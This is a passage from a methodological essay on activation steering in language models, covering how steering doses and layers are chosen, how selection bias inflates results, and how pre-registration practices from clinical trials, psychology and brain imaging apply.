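A relative dose of 0.1 moves the activation by a tenth of its own length. Pinto tested this kind of unit by dividing each chat midpoint by the model's typical activation length. The largest of the six midpoints was 479 times the smallest in raw units, and still 22 times the smallest after the division. The five midpoints other than Gemma's were then within a factor of 2.7 of each other, so without Gemma the unit would have seemed to work. Activation length evidently accounts for much of the difference between models, but a relative dose of 0.1 can still be weak in one model and overwhelming in another.

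Activation length also doesn't explain why the dose a model needed shifted between chat and agent. Activations were 9 to 14% shorter in the agent, so the same raw dose was larger relative to them. If length alone explained the shifts, every model would need a lower dose in the agent, but Llama needed a higher one.

The unit of dose also affects comparisons between layers. Activation norms usually grow from layer to layer, so a sweep that uses the same raw doses everywhere applies the largest doses, relative to the activation norm, at the early layers. The layer with the strongest effect may simply be the one that the chosen doses happened to suit. Testing a wide range of doses at each layer guards against this, as does scaling the dose to that layer's activation norm.

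### Doses far above natural changes

A dose can also be compared with the size of the natural changes in activations that occur when the prompt changes. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used this comparison to test what an effective steering vector does. One interpretation is that the vector puts the model into the state it would naturally be in when performing the task. If so, a push about as large as a natural change should be enough.

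Shih and colleagues gave a Qwen and a Llama model prompts with ten worked examples of a task followed by a new word. In the correct prompts for a translation task, for example, each English word was paired with its Spanish translation. The shuffled prompts paired the same translations with the wrong words, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The researchers built a steering vector from the outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts, chose the layer and dose on calibration data, and added the vector while the model read 64 new shuffled prompts.

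As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the matching correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. They measured each effect as a share of this replacement's effect.

| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector relative to the median natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Effect at the calibrated dose | 54% | 82% |
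| Effect after shrinking the vector to natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect of replacing the activation at one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The vectors worked only when they were far larger than any typical difference between the two kinds of prompt. This counts against the idea that they recreate the model's natural state at that layer, but it does not show that the model has no such state. Replacing the activation at a single layer with the genuine one also had almost no effect, so the relevant information may be spread over several layers or tokens.

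Shih and colleagues also tried four other directions at the same length: the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled versions of the prompt, the average of that difference over other prompts, the steering vector for another task, and a random direction. In Llama, only the original steering vector had a large effect, and the effects of the others ranged from −32% to 8%. In Qwen, the random direction reached 18%, but the other three, including the vector for another task, reached 61 to 67%, more than the original vector's 54%. A large effect at the calibrated dose therefore does not show that the vector is specific to its task.

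Shih and colleagues say they chose these settings for their strong steering effect. Their experiment therefore tests how steering works when it is effective, and they say it does not test how often steering succeeds across tasks or layers. The same choice may have favoured unusually large doses, so the factors of 77 and 26 may not be typical of steering.

### Different prompts and different models

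A dose-response curve normally shows an average over prompts, which can hide opposite reactions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 datasets and two models. They tested seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5 and summarised each curve by its slope, which they called steerability. In several datasets, almost half of the prompts had a negative slope, meaning the vector moved the answer away from the intended behaviour.

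A higher dose can raise a steering vector's average effect while still moving some prompts the wrong way. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by 3 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 40%, for an average effect of +1. If effects are proportional to dose, doubling the dose doubles the average to +2, so the tuned dose looks better by that measure. But it now lowers the logit difference by 4 on the same 40% of prompts.

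Some of the variation came from the question format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer positions when they built the vectors, but the models were still easier to steer towards option A in some datasets and towards option B in others. According to Pinto, they also repeated the slope analysis with other dose ranges, and the overall trends stayed highly consistent. A slope summarizes the effect reasonably well at low doses, where the curve is still close to a straight line.

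Steering effects vary at least as much between models as between prompts. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method was the function vector, which Shih and colleagues also used. With default settings, function vectors brought a model given no examples to at least 90% of its accuracy with five examples in 20% of the combinations of model and task. After a search over the dose and the number of attention heads, they did so in 52%.

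Someone who tested only the default dose could wrongly conclude that function vectors don't work in a given model. The 52% is also optimistic. Da Silva and colleagues tried eight doses from 0.5 to 64, eight numbers of heads and every layer, and kept the best score on 50 word pairs. In a model with 32 layers, that means choosing the best of 2,048 settings, which probably pushed some combinations over the 90% line by chance. Even so, nearly half of the combinations stayed below it, the best layer varied widely across models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer.

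### Injected concepts and the 20% result

The success rate reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) applies to one layer and a narrow range of doses. The paper tested whether Claude models can notice changes to their own activations. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the steering vector for a word such as "bread", and asked whether the model detected anything. A trial succeeded if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly.

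Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and the best strength, 2. A strength of 4 did about as well. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

The web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also reports that Opus 4.1's success rate peaked sharply at one layer. Injections in later layers sometimes made the model mention the word without recognising it as an injected thought. In a separate control with ordinary yes-or-no questions, high strengths made the answers incoherent. The model noticed random vectors only at a greater length, equal to that of a concept vector at strength 8, and then in 9 of 100 trials.

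In a related experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had injected the matching concept beforehand. The best layer for this effect was slightly past the middle of the model, and the layer that had produced the 20% was ineffective. Anyone who had kept that layer from the detection experiment would have missed the effect.

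The 20% cannot all be luck in the sweep, because if the true success rate were zero at every setting, every measured rate would be zero too. But with one trial for each of 50 words, the standard error would be almost 6 points, so a true rate of 15% could easily have shown up as 20%. Lindsey also compared the Claude models using the best layer and strength for each, so small differences between them call for the same caution.

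*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the detection experiment with open models. Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers, noticed and named the injected concept most often at layer 37 and strength 4, the setting used for most of the paper. At that setting, the model detected 242 of 500 concepts at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often. The average detection rates for the two groups were 66% and 9%, or about 37% overall. At strength 2 in the same layer, the model detected 10.8% of injections and both detected and named 4.6%. It made no false claims when nothing was injected.

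Detection also depended on the wording of the prompt. Several versions produced moderate detection rates without false positives. When Macar and colleagues gave no explanation and only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, it detected fewer injections and produced more false positives. Detection rates have to be reported alongside false positive rates. For example, the version of Gemma without chat training reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42% of trials that did not.

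Choosing the setting with the highest detection rate can also select one where the score measures something other than detection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it detected an injected thought and compared the logits of "YES" and "NO" across eight layers and five strengths. At layer 0 and strength 5, the adjusted accuracy was 97.3%, where guessing would give 50%. At the same strength, it was 70.1% at layer 4 and stayed within about 3 points of 50% from layer 12 on.

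Hahami and colleagues then injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the best setting, the injection moved the logit difference towards "YES" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the unrelated ones. The two shifts were almost identical across all 40 settings. The vector had made "YES" a more likely answer to any question. On average the model still answered "NO", because its logit difference without an injection was 3.96 towards "NO". The accuracy was high because Hahami and colleagues had subtracted this baseline before scoring.

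The objection may not apply to Claude, since Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in affirmative answers to unrelated questions. Hahami and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on a task that a general shift towards "YES" cannot solve. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model to identify the sentence. Accuracy reached 88% at layer 2 and strength 5, compared with 10% by guessing. It fell to chance beyond layer 8, whereas the best layers for detection in Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemma3-27B were both well past the middle of the model.

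## Choosing the layer and dose without using the test results

An experimenter can avoid using the test scores by taking the layer and dose from earlier work, choosing them on other prompts, or predicting a layer from activations. Two other procedures search all the data and then account for the search.

The procedures differ greatly in how many steered responses the model must generate. The table shows the number for each procedure in an experiment with 32 layers, 5 doses and 100 prompts.

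| Procedure | Input | Output | Steered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | A rule from earlier work | Score at one setting | 100 |
| Tuning split | Two halves of the prompts | Score of the locked setting on the second half | 8,050 |
| Nested cross-validation, 5 folds | All prompts, in rotation | Average score of the selection procedure | 16,000, or 64,100 if each fold needs a new vector |
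| Layer predictor | Activations, plus two halves to choose and test the dose | Score at the predicted layer | 300 |
| Maximum-over-grid test | The full grid for the vector and 19 random directions | A p-value for the best setting | 320,000 |

### A default fixed in advance

The procedure that requires the least work is to pick a setting by rule, such as "steer at the middle layer", and test only that setting. This avoids selection bias because there is no search. Doses have no common unit, which makes a default dose harder to find than a default layer, so many studies fix the layer and tune the dose.

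A default layer that works in one model family can fail in another. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* used steering vectors while fine-tuning models, by default at the layer just past the middle. With the vectors, three Qwen models improved on ordinary fine-tuning in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama-3.2-3B, the better of the two steering methods gained only 0.23 points on average. In a later layer sweep on Llama, steering at layers 10, 13 and 19 beat ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, but steering at the default, layer 15, did not.

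In other cases a default performs almost as well as the best setting. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) compared a configuration fixed in advance with the best of 432 configurations. The fixed one improved the steering score by 20.80 percentage points and the best one by 21.03, a difference of 0.23 points. Choosing the configuration on all but one of the experiment's 24 cells and scoring it on the cell left out also gave 21.03, so selection bias was negligible.

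### Effects that a fixed setting misses

The main objection to a fixed setting is that it can miss a real effect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, for example, Billa (2026) built a vector from 20 prompts whose answer is "Paris" and 20 whose answer is "London", then tried to make two small models answer "Paris" to the London prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the middle layer, 13 of 26, left the completions unchanged. At layer 22, which Billa had predicted from activations, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering had no effect at layer 8 of 16 and a clear effect at layer 13.

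The demonstration is small, but it shows that a vector's failure at the middle layer is not evidence that it fails everywhere. An experimenter who had tested only layer 13 could correctly report only that the vector had no effect there. The middle layer can also work well. In a test on refusal, Billa found strong steering effects from the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct onwards.

An experimenter can meet this objection without choosing the layer by its test score, either by searching on separate prompts or by fixing a short list of settings in advance and correcting for the number of settings. In the earlier example of a useless vector tested on 100 prompts, correcting for six settings would raise the score needed to pass only from about 58% to about 62%, compared with 67% for all 160. Three layers at two doses each therefore cover much of the model with a modest loss of sensitivity.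 If all six fail, the experimenter can still explore further, as long as they then use new prompts to test any setting they find.

### A tuning split and a locked dose

With a tuning split, the experimenter searches on some of the prompts, fixes the best setting, and runs it once on the rest. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used 132 scenarios for the search and another 132 for the evaluation. The search gave equal weight to the quality of the model's reasoning and to the gain in the target values. This gain was measured against the unsteered model, so values the model already expressed did not count toward a setting's score.

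Using half of the prompts to choose the layer and dose makes the test result noisier, because only the other half remain for the test. With a small tuning set, researchers may also choose a poor setting. This can make a good vector look weak, but it does not inflate the test score.

Kelkar and colleagues, whose role vectors for reducing sycophancy came up earlier, used a more elaborate version. Their benchmark has 300 questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. They showed each question with the answers in both orders because Gemma strongly favours option A. The layers, 22 of 46 in Gemma and 32 of 64 in Qwen, came from the library that supplied the role vectors. Kelkar and colleagues then proceeded as follows:

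1. They split the questions into equal tuning and test halves, keeping both orderings of a question together.
2. They ran each role vector at eight nonzero doses, four in each direction, along with ten random vectors at the same doses.
3. For each of five tuning seeds (numbers that control the random parts of a run), they picked the dose at which the role vector differed most from the average random vector, in the direction they had predicted.
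4. They locked the mode, meaning the dose that came out most often across the five seeds.
5. They ran the locked dose with three test seeds, each with 150 test questions.
6. For each test seed, they compared every question's score with and without steering in a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences. They then applied Holm correction across the vectors.

Holm correction guards against false positives when a study runs several tests. With 11 tests, as on Gemma, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/11, the next below 0.05/10, and so on until one fails. Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate passed with all three test seeds on both models. On average, they reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen. Results from the three seeds are not independent confirmations, because three sets of 150 questions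 drawn from 300 must overlap.

Some tuning and test questions also overlapped across seeds. No question was in both halves for the same seed, but the locked dose depended on all five tuning seeds, so a question in one seed's test half could have influenced the dose through another seed's tuning half. Kelkar and colleagues later reconstructed the splits from their released code and found 19, 18 and 22 such questions among the 150 test questions for each of the three test seeds. The remaining 131, 132 and 128 questions, or 85 to 88%, played no part in tuning. They have not measured how much the overlap affected the results.

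The effect is probably small with only eight doses to choose from, but the same mistake could be much worse elsewhere. If each of five seeds drew its own random half for tuning, a question in one seed's test half would have a 15 in 16 chance of appearing in at least one of the other four tuning halves. Researchers can avoid this by setting the test questions aside once, before any seed runs, and drawing every tuning set from the rest.

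The selection rule also had weaknesses. Kelkar and colleagues had predicted that steering towards the Peacekeeper role would increase sycophancy, but on Qwen the rule locked a dose of −200, which steers away from the role. At that dose, the Peacekeeper vector lowered the sycophancy score on the test questions by 0.71. Random vectors lowered it by 1.10, so Peacekeeper still scored higher than they did. The rule selected for this difference from random vectors, while the significance test measured the increase over no steering. A rule that optimises the same quantity as the final test would avoid the mismatch.

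The rule also ignored whether the text was still coherent. On Qwen, the Pacifist vector produced repetitive loops at a dose of 500, and Kelkar and colleagues left it out of the main results. In their tests on longer answers, Hundia and colleagues checked fluency before choosing a setting, and considered only settings where more than 28 of the 32 validation responses were at least passably fluent.

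### Nested cross-validation

In a tuning split, half of the prompts never count towards the reported score. Nested cross-validation lets every prompt count, but never towards the score of a setting it helped to choose. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026), a paper on estimating averages over a model's outputs, sets the procedure out as an algorithm. Adapted to steering, it works like this:

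1. Divide the prompts into five equal outer folds and hold one out.
2. Compare all settings by ordinary cross-validation within the other four folds.
3. Rebuild the vector at the winning setting, using all four folds.
4. Score it on the fold held out.
5. Repeat for each outer fold and average the five scores.

Cross-validation often needs no more responses than an ordinary sweep. If the experimenter builds the vector from separate contrast texts, each prompt's score at a given setting is the same in every fold. The experimenter can then generate all the responses once, pick the best setting on four folds at a time, and look up its score on the fifth. The number of responses in the example rises to 64,100 only if the experimenter also uses the scored prompts to build the vector.

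The average score across folds measures the selection procedure, not necessarily any single setting. If the procedure selects layer 12 in one fold and layer 20 in another, the average is not the score of either layer, so a paper should list the setting chosen in each fold. Related prompts, such as two versions of the same question, must also stay in the same fold.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studied whether a model's activations reveal that its answer is correct, using nested cross-validation with five outer and three inner folds. The search covered ten values for the number of dimensions in the classifier. The score was AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

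| Model | Nested selection | Fixed at 8 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.788 | 0.761 |

The right-hand column gives the score at a dimension the researchers chose, not the best score of the ten. Measuring the inflation would require comparing that best score with the nested one, so the column does not support the paper's conclusion that the choice of settings did not inflate its results. The nested scores are still sound estimates.

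### Predicting a good layer from activations

Layer predictors rank layers without generating any steered text, so they cannot favour a layer whose steered score was lucky. Hundia and colleagues used d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures how well the two groups of contrast texts separate along the steering vector. Each activation a gets a position on the line between the two group averages:

κ = 2(a − μ)·v / ‖v‖²

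Here μ is the midpoint between the averages and v is the steering vector. The average activation without the behaviour lies at −1 and the average with it at +1. Then

d′ = |mean(κ₊) − mean(κ₋)| / √(½(var(κ₊) + var(κ₋)))

where κ₊ and κ₋ are the positions of the texts with and without the behaviour. The numerator is always 2 on the texts used to build the vector, so d′ depends on how tightly each group clusters. If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4, and if they have a standard deviation of 1, it is 2.

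Hundia and colleagues computed each layer's d′ from activations they had already collected to build the vectors. They compared their full sweep of 110 layer and dose combinations with two shortcuts, which tried five doses at either the one layer or the three layers with the highest d′. The table gives the median share of the full sweep's improvement that each shortcut recovered.

| Where they recorded the activations | Top layer, 5 runs | Best of top three, 15 runs |
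|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answer | 83% | 97% |
| Average over a longer response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Some individual results were much worse than the medians suggest. On multiple-choice hallucination questions, steering at the top three layers raised Gemma's rate of the target behaviour from 32% to 76%, but the full sweep reached 96%. With longer responses, d′ also did poorly on survival instinct in Llama, where the top three layers scored 0.50 and the best layer scored 0.76. Vectors from the last token of the response were unreliable, particularly in Qwen.

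Billa developed another predictor, the Linear Accessibility Profile, which consists of three measurements at each layer. The main one, A_lin, uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to the activation at an earlier layer. A_lin is the share of prompts for which the resulting top token is the correct answer.

The second measurement, the probe gap, is how much this accuracy rises if a small trained network transforms the activation first. A large gap means the information is present but in a form the output step can't use. The third is how much the logits change in response to small random pushes. Billa advises against steering if A_lin stays below 0.05 at every layer and considers it likely to work if the peak exceeds 0.1. For a 32-layer model, calculating A_lin takes about a thirtieth as much computation as searching every layer.

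Billa tested the predictor on five groups of tasks in Gemma-2-2B. In four of them, the layer with the highest A_lin gave at least 99.7% of the best layer's effect. For geography, A_lin was highest at the final layer, which gave only 0.1%. In a second comparison, Billa excluded the final layer because its readings were anomalous, and A_lin was then highest at the best geography layer. A researcher would have to adopt that exclusion before seeing the test results, since it turns the predictor's only failure into a success.

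Steering at layer 24 for every task gave between 79% and 100% of the best effect, so a better default layer might have made the predictor nearly unnecessary here. The predictor's advantage is much larger over the middle layer than over a late one, at least for factual completions.

Across 24 concepts, A_lin also predicted how strongly steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with an A_lin near zero, which barely respond to steering. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models. Steering between "even" and "odd" had almost no effect despite an A_lin of 0.27. The method also requires a single correct token, and Hundia and colleagues point out that behaviours such as sycophancy do not have one.

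How well a layer separates the two groups is not, alone, a reliable guide to whether steering will work there. A high d′ means that the groups are well separated, but Billa found that a trained classifier could separate them with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including layers where steering did nothing. Steering at the layer where this classifier was most accurate raised the probability of the target answer in the sequence task by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. The results do not contradict each other, because d′ measures the size of the separation along the steering vector itself, while a classifier can use any direction.

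Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between the best layers for detection and steering in Llama-3.1-8B. Detection worked best at layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 20 for high-stakes situations, but the best steering block for each was layers 6 to 10. For deception, the best detection layer, 12, was inside the best steering block, layers 11 to 15.

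A researcher can also use a predictor to narrow a search. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) limited each search to 50 trials over all layers and nine doses, and used the results of earlier trials to guide later ones. This found strong settings more reliably than a regular grid with the same number of trials, but it still wasted many trials on unpromising layers. The paper therefore recommends first using activations to discard layers. A guided search still chooses the setting with the best measured score, so that setting needs a separate test.

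### Testing the maximum of the whole grid

An experimenter can also report every setting and test whether the best one beats what a random direction would reach after the same search. The steering vector and each of B random directions go through the full grid, with the same prompts, doses, vector lengths and coherence filter. The experimenter keeps only the highest score for each direction, and the p-value is

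p = (1 + number of random maxima at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 0.05 with 19 random directions but 0.09 with ten, so even a perfect result with ten would miss the usual 5% level. The large number of responses is the main drawback.

With this test, the experimenter doesn't need to know how many independent tries the grid amounts to. If neighbouring settings share most of their noise, the random maxima are lower, and so is the score needed to pass. But the test only shows that some setting works better than chance, so measuring the size of the effect still requires new prompts.

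No known steering study has run this test with random directions, but two papers use the same principle for other searches. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into components called features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looked for features that respond differently to two groups of texts, and the largest difference it found was 31.55. The study repeatedly shuffled the group labels and compared 31.55 with the largest difference across all features in each shuffle. The test remains valid even if the feature with the largest difference changes from one shuffle to the next.

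*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared the representations of different models and reported the highest similarity over all pairs of layers. To estimate how high this maximum would be by chance, the study shuffled the pairing of inputs between the models and took the maximum again. It applied each shuffle to all layers at once, which kept the relations between layers intact. A steering test also needs to preserve these relations, because drawing an unrelated random direction at every layer could create more independent tries than the real sweep has, which would make the test too strict.

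The experimenter must also decide what "random" means. *SteerCheck* used three kinds of control direction:

- An isotropic direction points anywhere in activation space with equal probability and matches the steering vector only in length.
- A subspace direction is random within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most.
- A sign-randomised direction comes from the same contrast pairs as the steering vector, but with the two members of each pair swapped at random before averaging.

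A steering vector often outperforms an isotropic direction easily, because most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have little to do with the model's behaviour. A sign-randomised direction is a stricter comparison, and it also preserves the relations between layers if the experimenter swaps the same pairs at every layer. Its weakness is that it can still partly point along the steering vector.

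The test compares the steering vector with the whole set of random maxima rather than with the single strongest random direction, which may have a real effect. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) found that a random search over changes to a model's weights can improve its performance on a task, and that the improvement grows roughly as √(log N) for N tries. If the steering vector had to beat the strongest random direction, the threshold would keep rising with the number of directions tried.

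Even without this test, reporting every setting tried prevents some misreadings. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* reported results for all six steering strengths, with 100 story seeds per condition. At strength 4, the 95% intervals excluded zero in both steering directions, but both corrected p-values were 0.0549, just above the significance threshold. Both directions differed significantly from no steering only at strengths 16 and 32. The correction covered comparisons within each strength but not the choice among the six, so reporting only the best strength's p-value would have overstated the evidence.

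### Equal search for baselines and controls

Testing on new prompts removes the bias from reusing data, but not the advantage of a method whose settings were searched for more carefully. Bajwa and Poesio compared three directions: the difference between group averages, the weights of a classifier, and the weights of a classifier that learns which tokens matter. They chose the steering layers on training data, so the test sets did not influence the choice. But they ran the layer sweep only with the difference of averages, then used the best five-layer block for all three directions. They disclose this as a "mild bias" towards that method.

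In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, the difference of averages steered best for deception and high-stakes situations, but part of its lead could come from the choice of layers. For sycophancy, the classifier that learns which tokens matter steered best even though the layers had been chosen for a competing method, so the unequal search cannot explain its lead. To find out how much the unequal search contributed to the other results, they would have to repeat the sweep for each method, which would take about three times as much computation.

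*AmbiSteer* (2026) also shared layers between methods. It chose the layers using vectors built from multiple-choice questions, then reused them for vectors built from free-form text. It tuned the dose separately for each type of vector. Reusing the layers saves computation and leaves fewer choices to make, but the free-form vectors might have done better at other layers.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tuned each steering method separately. For each of 500 concepts, they tried 14 doses on ten instructions, using five to pick the dose and the other five to score it. Prompting, which has no dose to tune, still scored higher, averaging 0.89 out of 2 compared with 0.54 for the best steering method. Steering may have scored lower than it could have because each dose was chosen using only five instructions and the methods were limited to layers with available sparse autoencoders.

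Equal budgets can also be too small for a fair ranking. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that in reinforcement learning tasks with continuous controls, the ranking of algorithms still depended on the number of trials even after the best scores had begun to level off. The paper suggests 25 to 50 trials per algorithm as a practical compromise. It is unknown whether steering methods need as many.

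A control can fail because its dose is wrong. In a side experiment, Kelkar and colleagues checked whether steered Qwen still answered 16 factual questions correctly. With a random vector, it gave 16 repetitive non-answers, while with the Skeptic and Judge role vectors it got every question right. But the random vector's dose was 2,000, a default carried over from the Gemma configuration, while the role vectors' dose was 200. Kelkar and colleagues point out the mismatch and do not treat the result as a matched control.

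### Reporting what was fixed, selected and post hoc

Readers can judge a result more easily if the paper separates its choices by when and how the researchers made them. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* has an appendix that sorts its choices into fixed, selected and post hoc, meaning made after seeing the results. The same format works for the study by Kelkar and colleagues:

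| Status | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Layer | Middle layers from the library of role vectors |
| Selected | Range of doses | Manual observation of where each model's text broke down |
| Selected | Dose for each vector | Eight nonzero doses, tuning questions, mode of five seeds |
| Post hoc | Vectors in the main analysis | Seven of eleven, with the other four in an appendix |
| Post hoc | Grading of factual answers | An AI reviewer regraded saved responses after keyword matching had missed correct ones |

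For each selected item, the paper should also give the data used to select it and the number of options tried. A table written after the experiment depends on the researchers' memory and honesty, unless a dated record from before the test backs it up.

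## How pre-registration came to machine learning from other sciences

A pre-registration is the dated record that would back up such a table. Machine learning researchers took the idea from fields that had used it for years and have better evidence of its effects.

### Trial registers and primary outcomes

Medical researchers set up the first registers of clinical trials in the 1960s, partly to help them recruit patients. Pre-registration in today's sense began in 1974, when Martin Johnson, an editor of the newly founded *European Journal of Parapsychology*, introduced it there to make experiments on the paranormal more rigorous, according to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023). He wanted experimenters to state their hypotheses and outline the experiment before they began.

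In medicine, registration became compulsory for many trials. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. According to *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), researchers must enter information including the trial's purpose, its design, who may take part, and the primary and secondary outcomes. Shortly after 2001, many major journals began requiring advance registration for publication.

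The primary outcome is the measurement used to decide whether the treatment worked. A heart trial may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and the width of the arteries, and a useless drug has a fair chance of appearing to improve at least one of them. If researchers name the primary outcome in advance, they can't later present whichever measurement came out best as the main result. Researchers running a steering experiment have a similar choice of measurements, such as a refusal rate, a logit difference and a judge model's score.

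### One trial to find the dose, another to test it

Drug developers also choose the dose in one set of trials and test the drug in another. In the first trials in people, researchers usually look for the highest tolerable dose. In the classic "3 + 3" design, three patients receive a low dose. If none of them has a severe side effect, the next three receive a higher one. If one patient does, three more receive the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if all three tolerate it. If two patients have severe side effects at the same dose, the researchers stop increasing it and go back to the dose below. Later trials compare a few tolerable doses for signs of benefit. Confirmatory trials then give the chosen dose to new patients and compare it with a placebo or the standard treatment.

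With so few patients, the search can easily go wrong. If 30% of patients react severely to a certain dose, the 3 + 3 rule still moves past it with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² × 0.7³ ≈ 0.49

or about half the time. A badly chosen dose can make a good drug fail or harm patients, but luck in the search cannot inflate the confirmatory result, because that result comes from other people.

The procedure applies fairly directly to steering. A coherence filter limits the dose much as severe side effects do in a drug trial, and the locked dose that Kelkar and colleagues used on their test questions corresponds to the dose in a confirmatory trial. Steering experimenters can also find new prompts much more easily than trial researchers can find new patients.

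### Undisclosed choices in psychology

Psychologists call the choices open to a researcher during a study "researcher degrees of freedom", a term that Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn popularised in 2011. Examples include when to stop collecting data, which participants to exclude and which outcome to report. Each choice may be defensible, but even an honest researcher who makes them after seeing the results can often get a statistically significant result from noise.

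Gelman and Loken added in 2013 that this can happen even when the researcher runs only one analysis, as long as different data would have led to a different one. Suppose an experimenter looks at a few steered responses, finds them too weak, and doubles the dose before running the full test. The paper would report one dose and one test, even though the experimenter chose the dose partly based on the first responses.

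In 2015, a group of psychologists reported on their attempts to repeat published studies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that 97% of the original studies had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and that the replications' effects were about half as large. Undisclosed choices were only one likely cause of the gap. Journals also prefer positive results, and small studies reach significance mainly when chance exaggerates the effect.

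Psychologists responded with pre-registration and with a new kind of paper, the registered report, which the journal *Cortex* was the first to offer. Reviewers judge the introduction and methods before the study begins. If they approve, the journal commits itself to publishing the paper however the results turn out. Binney, Smith and colleagues, in *Practical Routes to Preregistration*, compare this with other ways to register:

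| Route | Who checks the plan | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in an online repository | Nobody, apart from light screening on some sites | A dated record, quickly |
| Published protocol | Reviewers or the journal's editors | A citable plan |
| Registered report | Reviewers, before the study begins | A promise of publication |

More flexible versions of the registered report are also emerging. Posting an entry to a repository is the easiest way to pre-register but controls bias the least. Researchers can keep an entry private for up to four years on the Open Science Framework, a widely used repository, and indefinitely on its competitor AsPredicted. A dishonest researcher could therefore register several conflicting predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Few if any journals require reviewers to compare the paper with its registration.

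### Choosing and testing a brain region on the same data

The closest precedent for choosing a layer comes from brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, a sign of nerve activity, in up to several hundred thousand small cubes of tissue called voxels. Researchers usually study only some of these voxels in detail. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed that selecting voxels and testing them on the same data can distort the results, a mistake known as double dipping or circular analysis.

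In Kriegeskorte and colleagues' first example, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They split the data only after this selection, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the volunteer's task with more than 90% accuracy, but the accuracy was just as high when they repeated the whole analysis on random numbers.

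They then selected the voxels without using the test runs. Accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance (50%). On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The circular analysis had exaggerated the real effect for the kind of object and produced a false effect for the task from noise.

The runs were split into training and test sets only after all of them had been used to choose the voxels. A steering experimenter makes the same mistake by choosing the layer on all the prompts and then dividing them into one set for building the vector and another for testing it. The distortion should be smaller in steering, because a sweep has far fewer settings than a brain scan has voxels. The experimenter also picks only one setting, while a classifier can combine small chance effects from many voxels.

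Using strict statistics to make the selection does not solve the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They searched for the region by looking for voxels more active in A than in D, correcting for the number of voxels, and then compared A with B within the region they found. The true difference was zero, but A was significantly higher in 20 of 100 simulations, when a valid test at the 5% level should give about 5. This happened because the search was more likely to include voxels at the region's edge if noise had raised their activity in A.

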